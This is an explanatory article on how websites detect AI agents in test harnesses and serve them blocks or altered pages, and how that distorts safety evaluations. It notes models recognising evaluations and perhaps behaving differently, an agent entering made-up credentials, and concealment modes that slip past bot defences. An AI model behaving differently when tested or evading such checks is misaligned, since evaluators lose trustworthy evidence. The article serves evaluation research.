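# When Software Detects the Test Setup and Treats an AI Agent Differently

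## What does it mean for software to treat a test agent differently?

An AI agent is a model that acts in software over many steps. It reads a page or screen, clicks, types or calls a tool, then takes in the result and continues. Companies sell agents that browse the web, shop and operate phones. Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations on such agents, which test whether an agent does harm, resists manipulation or respects limits. Much of this testing happens on real websites and apps because laboratory copies leave a lot out. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, point to the date pickers, pop-ups and embedded frames on live sites, which mock sites mostly lack. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, ran misuse tests on physical phones because they judged that virtual environments could not reproduce the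 apps faithfully.

Real sites and apps also have defences against automated programs. A site that detects one may refuse it, show it different content or restrict its account later. The tester then records how the agent behaved in a situation that the agent's users may never put it in.

An agent's environment is the websites, apps and services on which it acts. The harness is the equipment that runs the agent in a test: the browser or imitation phone, the automation software, the network connection, the accounts and the logging. In deployment, real users run the agent with their own devices, accounts and networks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks its calls and handles grading. The wider sense is more useful here because the model reaches a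 website only through a browser, a network address, an account and a pattern of clicks, most of which belong to the harness in a test.

### One task, three pages

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to know whether an agent will commit payment fraud on request. The evaluator tells the agent to buy a gift card from an online shop using someone's name and card number without their consent. The cardholder is fictional, so nobody loses money. The evaluator runs the test three times, and the grader records each run as "purchase" or "no purchase".

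In one run, the shop serves its normal page. The agent finds the gift card, puts it in the basket and stops at the payment form, explaining that it will not use another person's card. In another run, the shop's software flags the visitor as a likely program and shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The agent tries it a few times and gives up. In the third run, the shop returns a catalogue that looks normal but omits the gift cards. The agent searches, finds none and reports that the shop does not sell them.

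The grader records "no purchase" for all three runs, but the agent refused the fraud only in the run with the normal page. In the CAPTCHA run, it never reached the payment form and may have been willing to fill it in. The run with the missing product is worse for the evaluator because the log contains no error or challenge, so a reader would conclude that the shop has no gift cards. An agent that commits fraud at every opportunity could leave the same transcript as one that never does. Kirgis and colleagues note more generally that two runs can produce identical final outputs and still differ in critical ways.

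How far a run gets also matters because agents often refuse late. In phone tests by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-medium refused 37.9% of misuse instructions when it saw only the home screen, and 76% of a smaller set of tasks when it worked on a real phone. The gap is not an exact measure because the two sets of tasks differ in size, but Sun and colleagues observe that an agent may comply at the first step and refuse only partway through. A challenge page that stops such a run midway keeps testers from seeing whether the agent would have refused or completed the fraud.

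Something close to the CAPTCHA run has happened in practice. In *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, an agent had to apply for a rental on the property site Zillow. It met a verification page, correctly identified it as bot protection, failed to get past it and moved to a rental site without one. There it reached the search box, went idle and submitted nothing. The grader recorded a failure, which is reasonable in a test of competence. Had the task been a fraudulent application, the same transcript could have been recorded as a harmless run. Akkil and colleagues found that some evaluations of web agents count CAPTCHAs as failed tasks, while others do not report on them at all. Counting them as failures makes an agent look less capable than it is in a test of ability, but makes it look better in a safety test, where not finishing is the good outcome.

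A challenge page can also prompt behavior that the normal page would not. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes how web agents behaved on sites that researchers had set up to observe them. Anthropic's Claude, working in the Chrome browser, refused to solve one vendor's CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. The study labels these refusals "BLOCKED", so that label can hide a real refusal, although an evaluator can learn little about how an agent handles stolen cards from its refusal to solve a CAPTCHA. Another agent, Skyvern, sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly or entered made-up credentials to try to open an account. A safety evaluator would want to count the made-up credentials as misconduct, but a user whose browser passes the check might never see that behavior.

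### Why software checks for automation

Shops run these checks to stop abusive bots, not with AI evaluators in mind. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, keeps a catalogue of ways that programs abuse web applications. Its *Automated Threat* category has 21 entries, including scraping (copying content in bulk), scalping (buying up scarce goods to resell them) and cashing out. *OAT-001 Carding* describes repeated payment attempts to find out which cards in a stolen batch still work, and *OAT-019 Account Creation* covers opening accounts in bulk for later misuse. An early draft of the catalogue, *Automated Threats to Web Applications* (Watson, 2015), also listed cheating and game playing. Web standards bodies also treat the problem as a legitimate concern, and the mission statement of the W3C's *Anti-Fraud Community Group* mentions botnets and attackers who impersonate users.

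To the shop, the gift-card agent is a program using a stranger's card at checkout. If an evaluator repeats the run a hundred times, the activity looks a lot like carding, and the shop would be right to stop it.

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, mentions other motives that have less to do with crime. Sites may want to limit the load from heavy automated traffic, keep bots out of their visitor statistics, or withhold commercially sensitive information such as prices. Of these, withholding information is the contested one. Some people defend a site's right to decide what it tells to whom, while others object that nobody can see it happening. So "legitimate" describes most of the motives an evaluator is likely to run into, though not every motive.

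There is also some evidence that sites refuse recognised automated names in general. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested the same pages under different declared names and compared the responses with what an ordinary browser received. Roughly one popular site in five refused a client that called itself ChatGPT's agent, and about as many refused one that called itself Google's search crawler. Nothing in these results suggests that sites single out people who run tests; a test harness is refused because it resembles other automated traffic.

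### Recognition by the environment and recognition by the model

Much recent work on AI testing concerns a different kind of recognition, in which the model itself works out that it is in a test. This is usually called evaluation awareness, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define in *EvalDetectBench* as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment contexts. They showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier trained on internal activations to find the same distinction in all six models it examined.

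How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. Li and colleagues warn of errors in both directions, since a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are being tested. It also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

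In the gift-card case, evaluation awareness would mean that the agent reads the instruction, suspects that the cardholder is fictitious and declines for that reason. This could happen even if the shop served it the normal page throughout. When the shop's software recognises the harness, the model may suspect nothing and respond to whatever page it receives as it would in ordinary use. An evaluator who searched the model's reasoning or activations for signs of test awareness might find none, because the change is on the shop's server.

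The obvious remedy for each problem can make the other worse. A tester who worries about evaluation awareness makes the scenario more realistic, and a live shop is about as realistic as possible, but it also has the automation checks. A replica, a copy of the shop that the evaluator builds and runs, need not contain those checks, but it gives the model more chances to notice that it is looking at a copy.

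In a single run, the environment can recognise the agent and the model can recognise that it is being tested. A model that keeps meeting challenge pages, for example, could take them as a hint that its circumstances are artificial. The ClawBench agent concluded only that the page existed to stop automated visitors, so it recognised the check but not a test. Software's different treatment of a test agent depends on recognition by the environment, and the model's own awareness is relevant only where the two interact in this way.

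### Blocks, altered responses and delayed restrictions

An automation check is any test that software uses to decide whether a visitor is a program. Software reacts to the result in different ways, and the differences matter to an evaluator mainly because only some reactions leave a trace in the log.

A block is a refusal that the agent can see, such as an error page, a challenge or a forced logout. It leaves a trace, but often comes without an explanation. Nottingham notes that clients blocked by network address are not told why or what they should do.

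An altered response gives the agent different content from what an ordinary user would get, without telling it so. Chen and colleagues distinguish pages with parts removed, pages replaced by others, pages with text added and text addressed to the model. In their classification, the agent can see only an outright denial. Sometimes the concealment is deliberate. Cloudflare, which protects a large number of websites, explains in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) that blocking a malicious bot alerts its operator, who then changes approach. It therefore lets customers choose to lead suspected scrapers through a maze of machine-written pages "without letting them know they've been thwarted". The maze is meant for crawlers that ignore a site owner's wishes, and a shopping agent is unlikely to be sent into it.

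Many alterations are harmless. For example, some sites send known crawlers a ready-made version of a page that a browser would assemble by running scripts. An alteration threatens a safety result when it affects what the agent has to decide about, such as by removing a gift card. Removing a banner usually doesn't affect that decision.

In a delayed account restriction, the service lets the run finish and later limits or closes the account. Services can treat a network address the same way. *Avenir-Web* (2026) reports that anti-bot services frequently flagged the addresses of testers who repeatedly visited the same live sites to debug and check a web agent's runs. According to Nottingham, a block on an address can last indefinitely and also shuts out anyone else who uses it. Cloudflare adds the bots it catches in its labyrinth to a list of known bad actors.

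In this case, later runs give misleading results. If an evaluator tests one agent in the morning and another in the afternoon on the same account, and the shop restricts the account at noon, the afternoon agent will look safer.

### What it means for a result to carry over

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes safety evaluation as inferring from test performance how a model will behave under deployment conditions that the test did not include. The inference needs enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and grounds for thinking that a pass reflects a lasting property of the model and not just practice at the test. Differential treatment mostly makes the inputs less representative, because they include the pages an agent reads. Delayed restrictions can also make trials dependent on one another, since earlier runs may cause the account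 used in a later run to be restricted. Kaur's calculations of how much a clean result proves assume that trials are approximately independent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar standard to published studies by examining whether their testing conditions approximate realistic deployment.

A safety result carries over if the agent would make the same safety-relevant choice about as often in deployment as it did in the test. A blocked run can support some claims about deployment but not others. A run that ended at a CAPTCHA is no evidence that the agent will not pay with a stranger's card, but it is some evidence that a user who tries this at the same shop will not get a gift card, provided that the shop would also challenge the user's agent.

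That proviso is doubtful. The user may have a home connection and an account with years of purchases. Chen and colleagues also found that Anthropic's own page-fetching service, working from the company's published addresses, could fetch most of the pages that were blocked when the researchers' client used the same name. The mismatch can also run the other way. *Avenir-Web* suggests that site operators might put evaluators on an approved list, and users' agents could then meet blocks that didn't appear in the test.

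An evaluator cannot sort out any of these claims from a record that shows only "no purchase". Sun and colleagues label each run as a success, a refusal or some other failure, and they use the agent's closing message to tell a refusal from a mistaken belief that the job is done. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, sorts failed attacks into refusals, timeouts, blocks and invalid runs. Refusals made up 72.4% of them, so a grader who counted every failed attack as a refusal would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them. Even these more detailed labels do not explain the run with the missing gift card. The agent neither refused nor was blocked, so "other failure" is accurate but does not identify the cause. To find out more, the evaluator would have to look at what an ordinary customer got from the same shop at about the same time.

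## How can a website tell that a visitor is an AI agent?

The shop in the gift-card example must classify a visitor before its software can serve an agent a different page. It can use four kinds of evidence: the name the visitor gives, the network address it comes from, the traces its connection and browser leave, and its behaviour on the page. The name, the address and most technical traces are available as soon as a page loads, while evidence from behaviour builds up over the visit. A test harness can differ from a user's set-up on all four, even when both use the same model.

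### Declared identity

With each request, a browser sends a line of text that names the browser and the operating system. A program can put any text there, but many companies identify their programs truthfully. OpenAI publishes the name and network addresses of GPTBot, the crawler that collects training material, so that site owners can recognise it. Google's *Changelog* for March 2026 lists a new name, "Google-Agent", for agents that run on Google's servers and act at a user's request.

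Many agents use a full browser and pass on that browser's name. When the programmer Simon Willison inspected a visit from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, the agent identified itself as Chrome, and only the request's cryptographic signature pointed to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the signature lets site owners verify that a request comes from ChatGPT. Signing is voluntary, and in *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) name four of the seven agents they studied as not signing.

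A harness may send a website more information than the evaluator intended. Automation software often runs the browser without a visible window, and some browsers include this fact in the name they send to websites. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents to their own website and found such a name in every request from the set-ups that ran Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. When someone uses Anthropic's extension in their everyday copy of Chrome, the browser sends Chrome's usual name instead. A site that filters only by name could therefore block an agent during a test but admit one running in a user's own browser.

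### Network address

Every request comes from a network address, and commercial services keep records of who owns each address and whether anyone has reported abuse from it. Evaluators often use rented cloud servers, so many runs come from a few data-centre addresses, while a home user's address has a history of ordinary household browsing.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* measured how often an agent's network address is identified as a data centre's. Between January and May 2026, the researchers sent twelve tools, six of them agents built on language models, to nine protected test sites and one unprotected one. The defences included filters on declared names, CAPTCHAs, computing puzzles that a browser must solve before it gets the page, and Cloudflare's free products. When agents ran on the researchers' own computers, a reputation service marked none of their addresses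 as a data centre's. It marked 88% of the addresses used by ChatGPT's agent, which runs in the cloud, but only 1 or 2% of those used by two other cloud services, which routed their visits through home connections in the United States.

A website may treat a visitor differently depending on its network address. In one study, Cloudflare's free bot protection let through simple scraping programs that identified themselves by name. The researchers concluded from the logs that this protection acted only on traffic from known data centres, and their programs were running at a university. Two evaluators could therefore run the same script against the same shop and get different pages if one worked from a university office and the other used rented servers.

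Whether a home connection makes a test more realistic depends on where the agent normally runs. A cloud agent reaches the shop from the vendor's servers, so a tester who runs the same model from an office may have an address less likely to be flagged as automated than any real user's. For an agent that runs in the user's own browser, testing from rented servers is unrealistic.

### Traces of the connection and the browser

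Before a page loads, the browser and the server agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The browser first lists the methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list help identify the software that sent it. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read many other details, such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Researchers call a combination of such details a fingerprint.

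Much of a fingerprint describes the machine rather than the agent. Kang and colleagues could divide their six agents into two groups by the order in which the browser listed its encryption methods. They attribute the difference to the computers the agents ran on, because Chrome's order depends on whether the processor has special hardware for one of the methods. OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude's Chrome extension and the open-source agent Browser Use produced identical browser fingerprints when Wang and colleagues ran them on the same Mac. ChatGPT's cloud agent instead runs on its vendor's computer, wherever the user is. It reported 13 processor cores and the same unusual screen size in both Wang and colleagues' tests and those in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*.

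The two studies differ on how much browser traits reveal by themselves. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which agent, or a person, was behind each visit, and it reached an F1 score of 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken identifications. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reported a corresponding score of 0.93, with almost all the confusion between two modes of one cloud service. That study compared a different set of tools and also recorded which permissions each browser granted, which proved distinctive. Encryption traces alone scored only 0.42, because agents on a local computer often shared them with its ordinary browser. Combining address, connection and browser data raised the score to 0.99, so the classifier could separate nearly all the agents from people and from one another.

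The human data in that comparison is limited because it came only from the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers. Kang and colleagues recruited 30 people but, to protect their privacy, had them use the research team's laptop, so a classifier could partly succeed by recognising the laptop. When the team removed the features most likely to identify the laptop, the score for identifying people from connection traces fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Wang and colleagues had participants use their own computers, but still warn that people and agents may share browser fingerprints more often in practice than in their data.

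Stored cookies are another difference between a test and ordinary use. An agent that runs as an extension in a user's browser can use the cookies that sites have stored there over months, including those that keep the user logged in. Testers often start each run with an empty browser so that earlier runs don't affect later ones. A shop's website then finds no cookies from earlier visits at the start of each run.

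Contradictions between traces can matter more than any single trace. Several agents have a mode meant to hide automation, and every open-source agent in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* contained some mechanism for doing so. Two agents passed an invisible CAPTCHA in their normal mode but failed it with concealment switched on. In one case, concealment changed some browser details but not others, producing combinations that ordinary browsers rarely show. In the other, the visits came from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation. However, one concealment mode got past a defence that had stopped the same agent without it. An evaluator who uses an off-the-shelf agent may therefore be using concealment without having chosen it, and may encounter blocks that users of another product would not.

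### Behaviour over time

FP-Agent is the most detailed study of visitors' behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded every click, key press, scroll and pointer movement, and gave visitors three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a discussion forum. Seven agents performed about 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students performed 546 in total. A classifier that used only behaviour reached an F1 score above 0.99, while one that used browser traits reached 0.82.

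A person's pointer travels across the screen in a curve, while an agent's pointer appears at the spot it is about to click. People pause for varying times between keys and hold some keys down longer than others. Some agents fill a whole text field at once, and others type with gaps of a few thousandths of a second. Agents also scroll in jumps, sometimes straight to the item they need. But ChatGPT's agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students did on average, so a simple rule about the amount of scrolling would not separate people from agents.

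Much of this behavior comes from the automation software, not the model. In the source code of the open-source agent Skyvern, Wang and colleagues found a fixed pause between keystrokes that nearly matched the pause they had measured. Instructions also affect how an agent enters text. When the forum task told agents to type their reply instead of pasting it, Claude switched from filling the field all at once to pressing keys, though faster than any person could.

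If users run the same agent with the same automation software as the evaluator, its pointer will jump in deployment too, so its behaviour need not create a gap between the test and real use. A gap arises when the evaluator drives the model with different software from the product's. It can also arise when users log in by hand or take over at the payment page, because the visit then includes human movements.

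The near-perfect score holds for agents and tasks that the classifier had already seen. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score based on behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it above 0.93. The classifier also could not name an agent outside the seven, and students at one university are a narrow sample of online shoppers.

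These limits also affect the study's best-known result. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent the seven agents through the same tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, while FP-Agent detected all seven. Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, and the researchers think Cloudflare recognised it because it declared itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had trained on sessions from the same agents and only had to label recordings, whereas the study credited Cloudflare only for stopping a live visitor. If Cloudflare had recognised an agent and let it through, the study would have counted a miss. The result does show that six agents could finish ordinary tasks behind a widely used defence while behaving in ways that identified them as agents.

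A site needs time to observe a visitor's behaviour. Kang and colleagues found that names and connection traces identified visitors better during the first few requests, and that behaviour became about as useful later in the visit. With all signals combined, their classifier passed an F1 score of 0.6 after three requests. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that combined browser traits with behaviour stopped improving after about a minute, and one that used behaviour alone stopped after about three minutes. Both groups point out that a site could use such a classifier to change what it serves mid-visit, although neither observed a commercial site doing so. In the gift-card case, the shop could show the agent its normal front page and catalogue and intervene only near the payment form, so an evaluator who compared front pages would not detect the change.

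### One model in two harnesses

Kang and colleagues ran three open-source agents on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Their classifier could tell the three apart almost perfectly from the text sent with each request, without using any data on behaviour. The set-ups for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT left nearly identical network traces even though they used three companies' models, so the traces depended on the equipment rather than the model. Kang and colleagues suspect that the three set-ups shared infrastructure, but similar browser installations could also explain the match.

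An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through one harness on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained classifiers to identify the model from its actions and their timing. Average F1 scores were between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. They then repeated part of the experiment with six models and a second harness. A classifier trained on one harness scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on the other, about the same as guessing among six models. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy.

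Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent and asked only which model was behind it, so their result does not show that a site would take one harness for a bot and the other for a person. It does show that a model's behavior changes with the harness. They also warn that a site that has identified the model could show altered content to that model alone. An auditor who checked the page with a different model would then see nothing unusual.

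*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* gives more direct evidence that the harness changes what a model encounters on the web. The paper reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in several set-ups. The model got into all nine protected sites through Anthropic's Chrome extension. With Browser Use on a local computer, it failed to get into two, which both used the same CAPTCHA. With Browser Use's cloud service and concealment switched on, it failed to get into five. A safety test on those sites would therefore have given the same model different opportunities to do harm in each of these three set-ups.

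Some of these failures have little to do with recognition. The CAPTCHA that stopped Browser Use required an accurate click. Claude Opus 4.5, using the same Chrome extension that had worked so well for Sonnet, found the right place to click on it but failed to carry out the click. A harness can therefore affect both whether a site issues a challenge and whether the agent can perform the actions needed to pass it.

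### Detection without a block

All the tools in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* were identifiable, yet two of the agents got past every defence with at least one of the models tried. The classifiers in these studies had labelled examples of every tool, and their mistakes didn't turn away real customers. A shop that blocks a real customer by mistake loses a sale, and some site owners want to let agents in, for instance to book a train ticket for someone.

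Commercial products separate detecting a bot from deciding how to treat it. Cloudflare's *Bot management* describes a service for large customers that gives every request a score from 1 to 99, where 1 means that the request is certainly automated and scores below 30 usually indicate a bot. The site owner then sets rules for whether to admit the visitor, slow it down, present a challenge or block it. Two shops could buy the same service, see the same score for the same agent and serve it different pages. Detection scores therefore don't show how often sites refuse automated visitors.

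Scores can also shift over time, so Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines* advises customers to review their rules. It explains that the machine-learning system behind most detections now retrains frequently. Cloudflare also uses a cookie to combine a visitor's requests into a steadier score, but a harness that clears its browser before each run deletes that cookie. An evaluator who repeats a test a month later may meet a new challenge page even though the agent, the harness and the shop's rules have not changed.

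## How often are automated visitors refused or shown something else?

In 2026, three research teams measured how often thousands of popular websites refused automated visitors. They found refusal rates from almost zero to more than a quarter, depending on the browser, the name it sent and how far into the site it went.

### Refusals on the front page

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, sent automated browsers to the front pages of the top 10,000 sites on Tranco, a ranking of popular websites often used in research. They visited each site four times, using Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. All four visits came from the same address in a German data centre, close together in time, so any difference between them was probably due to the browser. A visit counted as blocked if the server returned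 an error code for forbidden access, too many requests or an unavailable service.

Chromium was blocked on 15.2% of sites when it ran without a window, compared with 6.8 to 7.2% for Chromium with a window and Firefox with or without one. Since Firefox did about equally well either way, hiding the window was not enough to cause the gap. Of the 6,936 sites that responded to both Chromium visits, 772 blocked only the windowless browser and 14 blocked only the one with a window. A follow-up experiment traced three-quarters of the extra blocks to the text that windowless Chromium sends to identify itself.

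An error code alone does not prove that a site was refusing bots. Of the 1,554 sites that blocked at least one of the four visits, 59% returned a page that matched a known bot-protection product. Another 23% blocked some browsers but not others, which an ordinary fault would rarely do. Gundelach and colleagues attribute both groups, 82% of the blocked sites, to bot detection. The remaining sites blocked every browser that received a response, perhaps because of the visitor's country or network, or because of a misconfigured server. With only a single run, an evaluator will often be unable to tell these cases apart. On Akamai's network, 103 of the 110 blocked sites returned pages that contained no vendor's text and looked just like an ordinary server error.

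Blocking depended much more on the company that delivers a site's pages than on the site's popularity. Cloudflare and Akamai both deliver pages for websites and sell bot protection. At least one of the four browsers was blocked on 37% of the sites that Cloudflare delivers and 26% of those on Akamai, compared with 5% on Google's network. The blocked sites are therefore not a random sample. For example, an evaluator who drops blocked shops from a fraud test keeps the shops with weaker bot defences, and these may also handle suspicious payments differently.

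Gundelach and colleagues argue that researchers cannot correct for this by balancing their samples, because they do not know a site's provider before they visit it. That seems too strong, since the same team looked up the providers of almost 900,000 domains in public address records. The harder problem is that blocked sites on Cloudflare may differ from unblocked ones, and weighting by provider cannot recover the content of the blocked pages.

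Far more sites checked for automation than blocked it. On 46% of the 7,944 sites that yielded usable data, scripts looked for traces that only automated browsers leave. The owners of these sites could start refusing automated browsers with little new software, so block rates could rise quickly. Few researchers would learn of the rise from published papers. Of the 81 web-measurement papers from 2020 to 2025 that the team reviewed, 83% did not mention blocking and 5% gave a block rate.

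### Refusals on later pages

An agent that has to pay for something must get well past a site's front page. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent automated visitors up to ten pages deep into 2,000 popular sites between July and October 2026. Some were conventional crawlers that opened links in a fixed order, and others were agents that used a language model to choose what to click. On the front pages that every crawler and agent setup tried, both kinds were refused at similar rates, between about 5 and 8%.

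Refusal rates diverged after the front page. Chromium under standard automation software was refused on 0.2% of front pages and 10.4% of the next five pages, on sites where it recorded at least six pages. The front-page rate is probably so low because a crawler refused at the front page rarely gets five more pages from that site. Firefox's rate rose by 4.9 percentage points, while the two agents' rates did not rise.

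The software that drove the browser accounts for more of this than the language model does. When the team kept the conventional crawler and changed only that software, Chromium's increase shrank from 10.1 points to 1.8. Simulated mouse movements made almost no difference. The network mattered here too. Standard Chromium was refused on 21.6% of the inner pages that Cloudflare delivered and 4.3% of the others. A tester who checks only that a shop's front page loads could miss a block that begins at the product page.

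Twenty-six people also browsed some of the same sites. On inner pages that both people and crawlers visited, sites refused the people at most 0.4% of the time and the agents never, but refused the standard automated set-ups 3.9 to 7.2% of the time. People were refused on 3% of front pages, so a site that blocks a test visitor might also have blocked an ordinary user. Signs of a bot check don't reliably indicate refusals either. Hidden challenge elements appeared on 17 to 24% of the agents' pages, more often than on the conventional crawlers' pages, although the agents were refused less often.

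Sakib and colleagues then tested whether a crawler that is blocked less often also records what people would encounter, by comparing the tracking companies whose software loaded with each page. Switching automation software, which had removed most of Chromium's later refusals, barely changed the number of tracking companies. The agents recorded 82 to 87% of the companies that people had encountered, while the conventional crawlers recorded 58 to 68%. But about half of the companies the agents recorded did not appear in the people's visits.

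Some of that surplus came from the agents' own actions. In a separate crawl that logged every click, one agent explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once, and confirmed consent usually brought in more advertising software. The agents also spent about four times as long on a page as the people did. An agent can therefore pass every check and still load different content than its user would have seen. Tracking companies are only distantly related to safety-relevant choices, and 26 people are a small sample of human browsing, but a low block rate in a safety test still shows only that the pages loaded.

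### Separating special treatment from ordinary change

Both teams counted refusals, but neither measured altered responses, such as a catalogue without gift cards. Comparing an agent's copy of a page with a browser's copy doesn't reliably reveal them, because pages often change for other reasons. Headlines rotate, and shops test new layouts on some visitors. Chen and colleagues designed their measurement system, PARALLAX, to deal with this problem.

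PARALLAX requests each page 18 times within a minute or two. The first and last requests use Chrome's name. The 16 in between, sent in random order, include one more as Chrome and 15 under other identities. These identities include ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's service uses when it opens a page for someone, and an invented research bot. In the main sweep, every request came from the same university network and left the same connection traces, so a consistent difference in the responses points to the declared identity. A safety test could use the same comparison with an agent's runs instead of single page requests.

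The two outer Chrome requests show how much the page changes by itself. PARALLAX breaks the main text of each copy into overlapping sequences of five words. The distance between two copies is the share of all their sequences that appear in only one of them, so it is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. PARALLAX takes the distance from the agent's copy to the closer of the two Chrome copies, then subtracts the distance between the Chrome copies:

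displacement = min[d(agent, first Chrome), d(agent, last Chrome)] − d(first Chrome, last Chrome)

Suppose a shop's offers rotate and its two Chrome copies differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, the displacement is 0.02, below the main sweep's threshold of 0.05. If the shop has replaced much of the catalogue in the agent's copy, so that it differs by 0.60, the displacement is 0.50 and PARALLAX flags the page. A second score counts words that appear only in the agent's copy, again after subtracting the page's normal turnover. It catches short additions that would barely change the displacement.

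The third Chrome request tests the thresholds. On a site that ignores the visitor's name, this copy should differ from the outer two about as much as the agent's copy does. Chen and colleagues therefore used half of the sites to choose thresholds that would wrongly flag this copy on at most 1% of sites, then checked them on the other half. The actual rate was 0.9%. When they instead counted any difference in the text, 7.2% of sites seemed to treat the third Chrome request differently, and 7.7 to 8.9% seemed to treat the AI names differently. Most of the special treatment this cruder method would report is therefore ordinary page change.

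PARALLAX found 97% of the known changes planted in a set of 1,480 test pages. It did worst when only about a tenth of the text was missing, catching 42% of those cases. It also misses new pictures, links or prices if the text stays the same. The hypothetical shop removes only one gift card from a long catalogue, so PARALLAX could easily miss the change.

### Which names sites refuse

The main sweep took place in October 2026 and covered 4,705 distinct sites from Tranco's top 10,000. ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of them, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The table gives Chen and colleagues' rates for some of the other names. ClaudeBot is Anthropic's crawler for collecting training data.

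| Declared name | Sites that refused it (%) | Sites that altered the page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third request) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| Googlebot | 21.6 | 5.3 |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8 | 4.1 |

The unknown bot was as clearly a program as ChatGPT-User, but far fewer sites refused it. Most refusals of ChatGPT-User must therefore have depended on the sites' defences recognising its name. When the team tried again four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred.

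An earlier study of news sites found similar rates. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) requested the front pages of almost 2,900 reputable news sites under two Anthropic crawler names. They made a neutral request before and after, and excluded sites that responded differently to the two neutral requests. They found that 24.8% of the sites refused ClaudeBot and 18.0% refused the other name.

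As in the study by Gundelach and colleagues, most refusals came from a few networks. Cloudflare and Akamai delivered 49% of the sites in the PARALLAX sweep and accounted for 75% of the refusals, but they seem to apply different rules. Of the sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which looks like a defence against bots of all kinds. Cloudflare seems to block particular bots by name, since 0.9% of the sites behind it refused the unknown bot and 27% refused ChatGPT-User.

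Among online shops, 29% refused the services that open pages for users, as did 37% of travel sites, compared with 12% of software and documentation sites. The travel figure comes from only 83 sites. Even so, agents are likely to spend money on shopping and travel sites, so the average over all sites probably understates how often a test of payment fraud would be blocked. Less popular sites refused these services less often, at 8 to 11% in a sample ranked between 10,000 and one million.

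Evaluators cannot find the refusing sites by reading robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists what crawlers should not visit. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals of user-serving names came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude those names. Of the sites that did exclude such a name, 62% served it the page anyway.

These requests used OpenAI's or Anthropic's agent names but did not come from either company. When the team used Anthropic's own fetching service to request 180 pages that had refused the team's requests under the name Claude-User, the service retrieved 77% of them. It did not open another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%. The sites had mostly been refusing requests that used the name without proof. An evaluator who uses a vendor's agent name on private equipment may therefore meet many blocks that the vendor's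 customers do not. However, the check covered only one vendor, and Anthropic's service differed from the researchers' program in its software as well as its address.

ChatGPT-User was refused less often from a home connection (16%) and from an Australian data centre (12%) than from the university. This does not show that sites readily accept traffic from data centres, because PARALLAX leaves out every site that refuses Chrome from the same address, and the smaller sweeps covered only front pages.

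None of the three teams measured what happens at a checkout. PARALLAX requested public pages from three locations over roughly a week, never logged in, and skipped shopping carts and search pages. Gundelach and colleagues saw only front pages, from one data centre. Sakib and colleagues went deeper into sites and collected data for longer, but their crawlers had no accounts either. A shop might be more suspicious of a new account that enters card details than of a visitor who reads a product page, or it might trust an account with years of purchases. These studies don't show which applies to a given agent.

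### Six forms of different treatment

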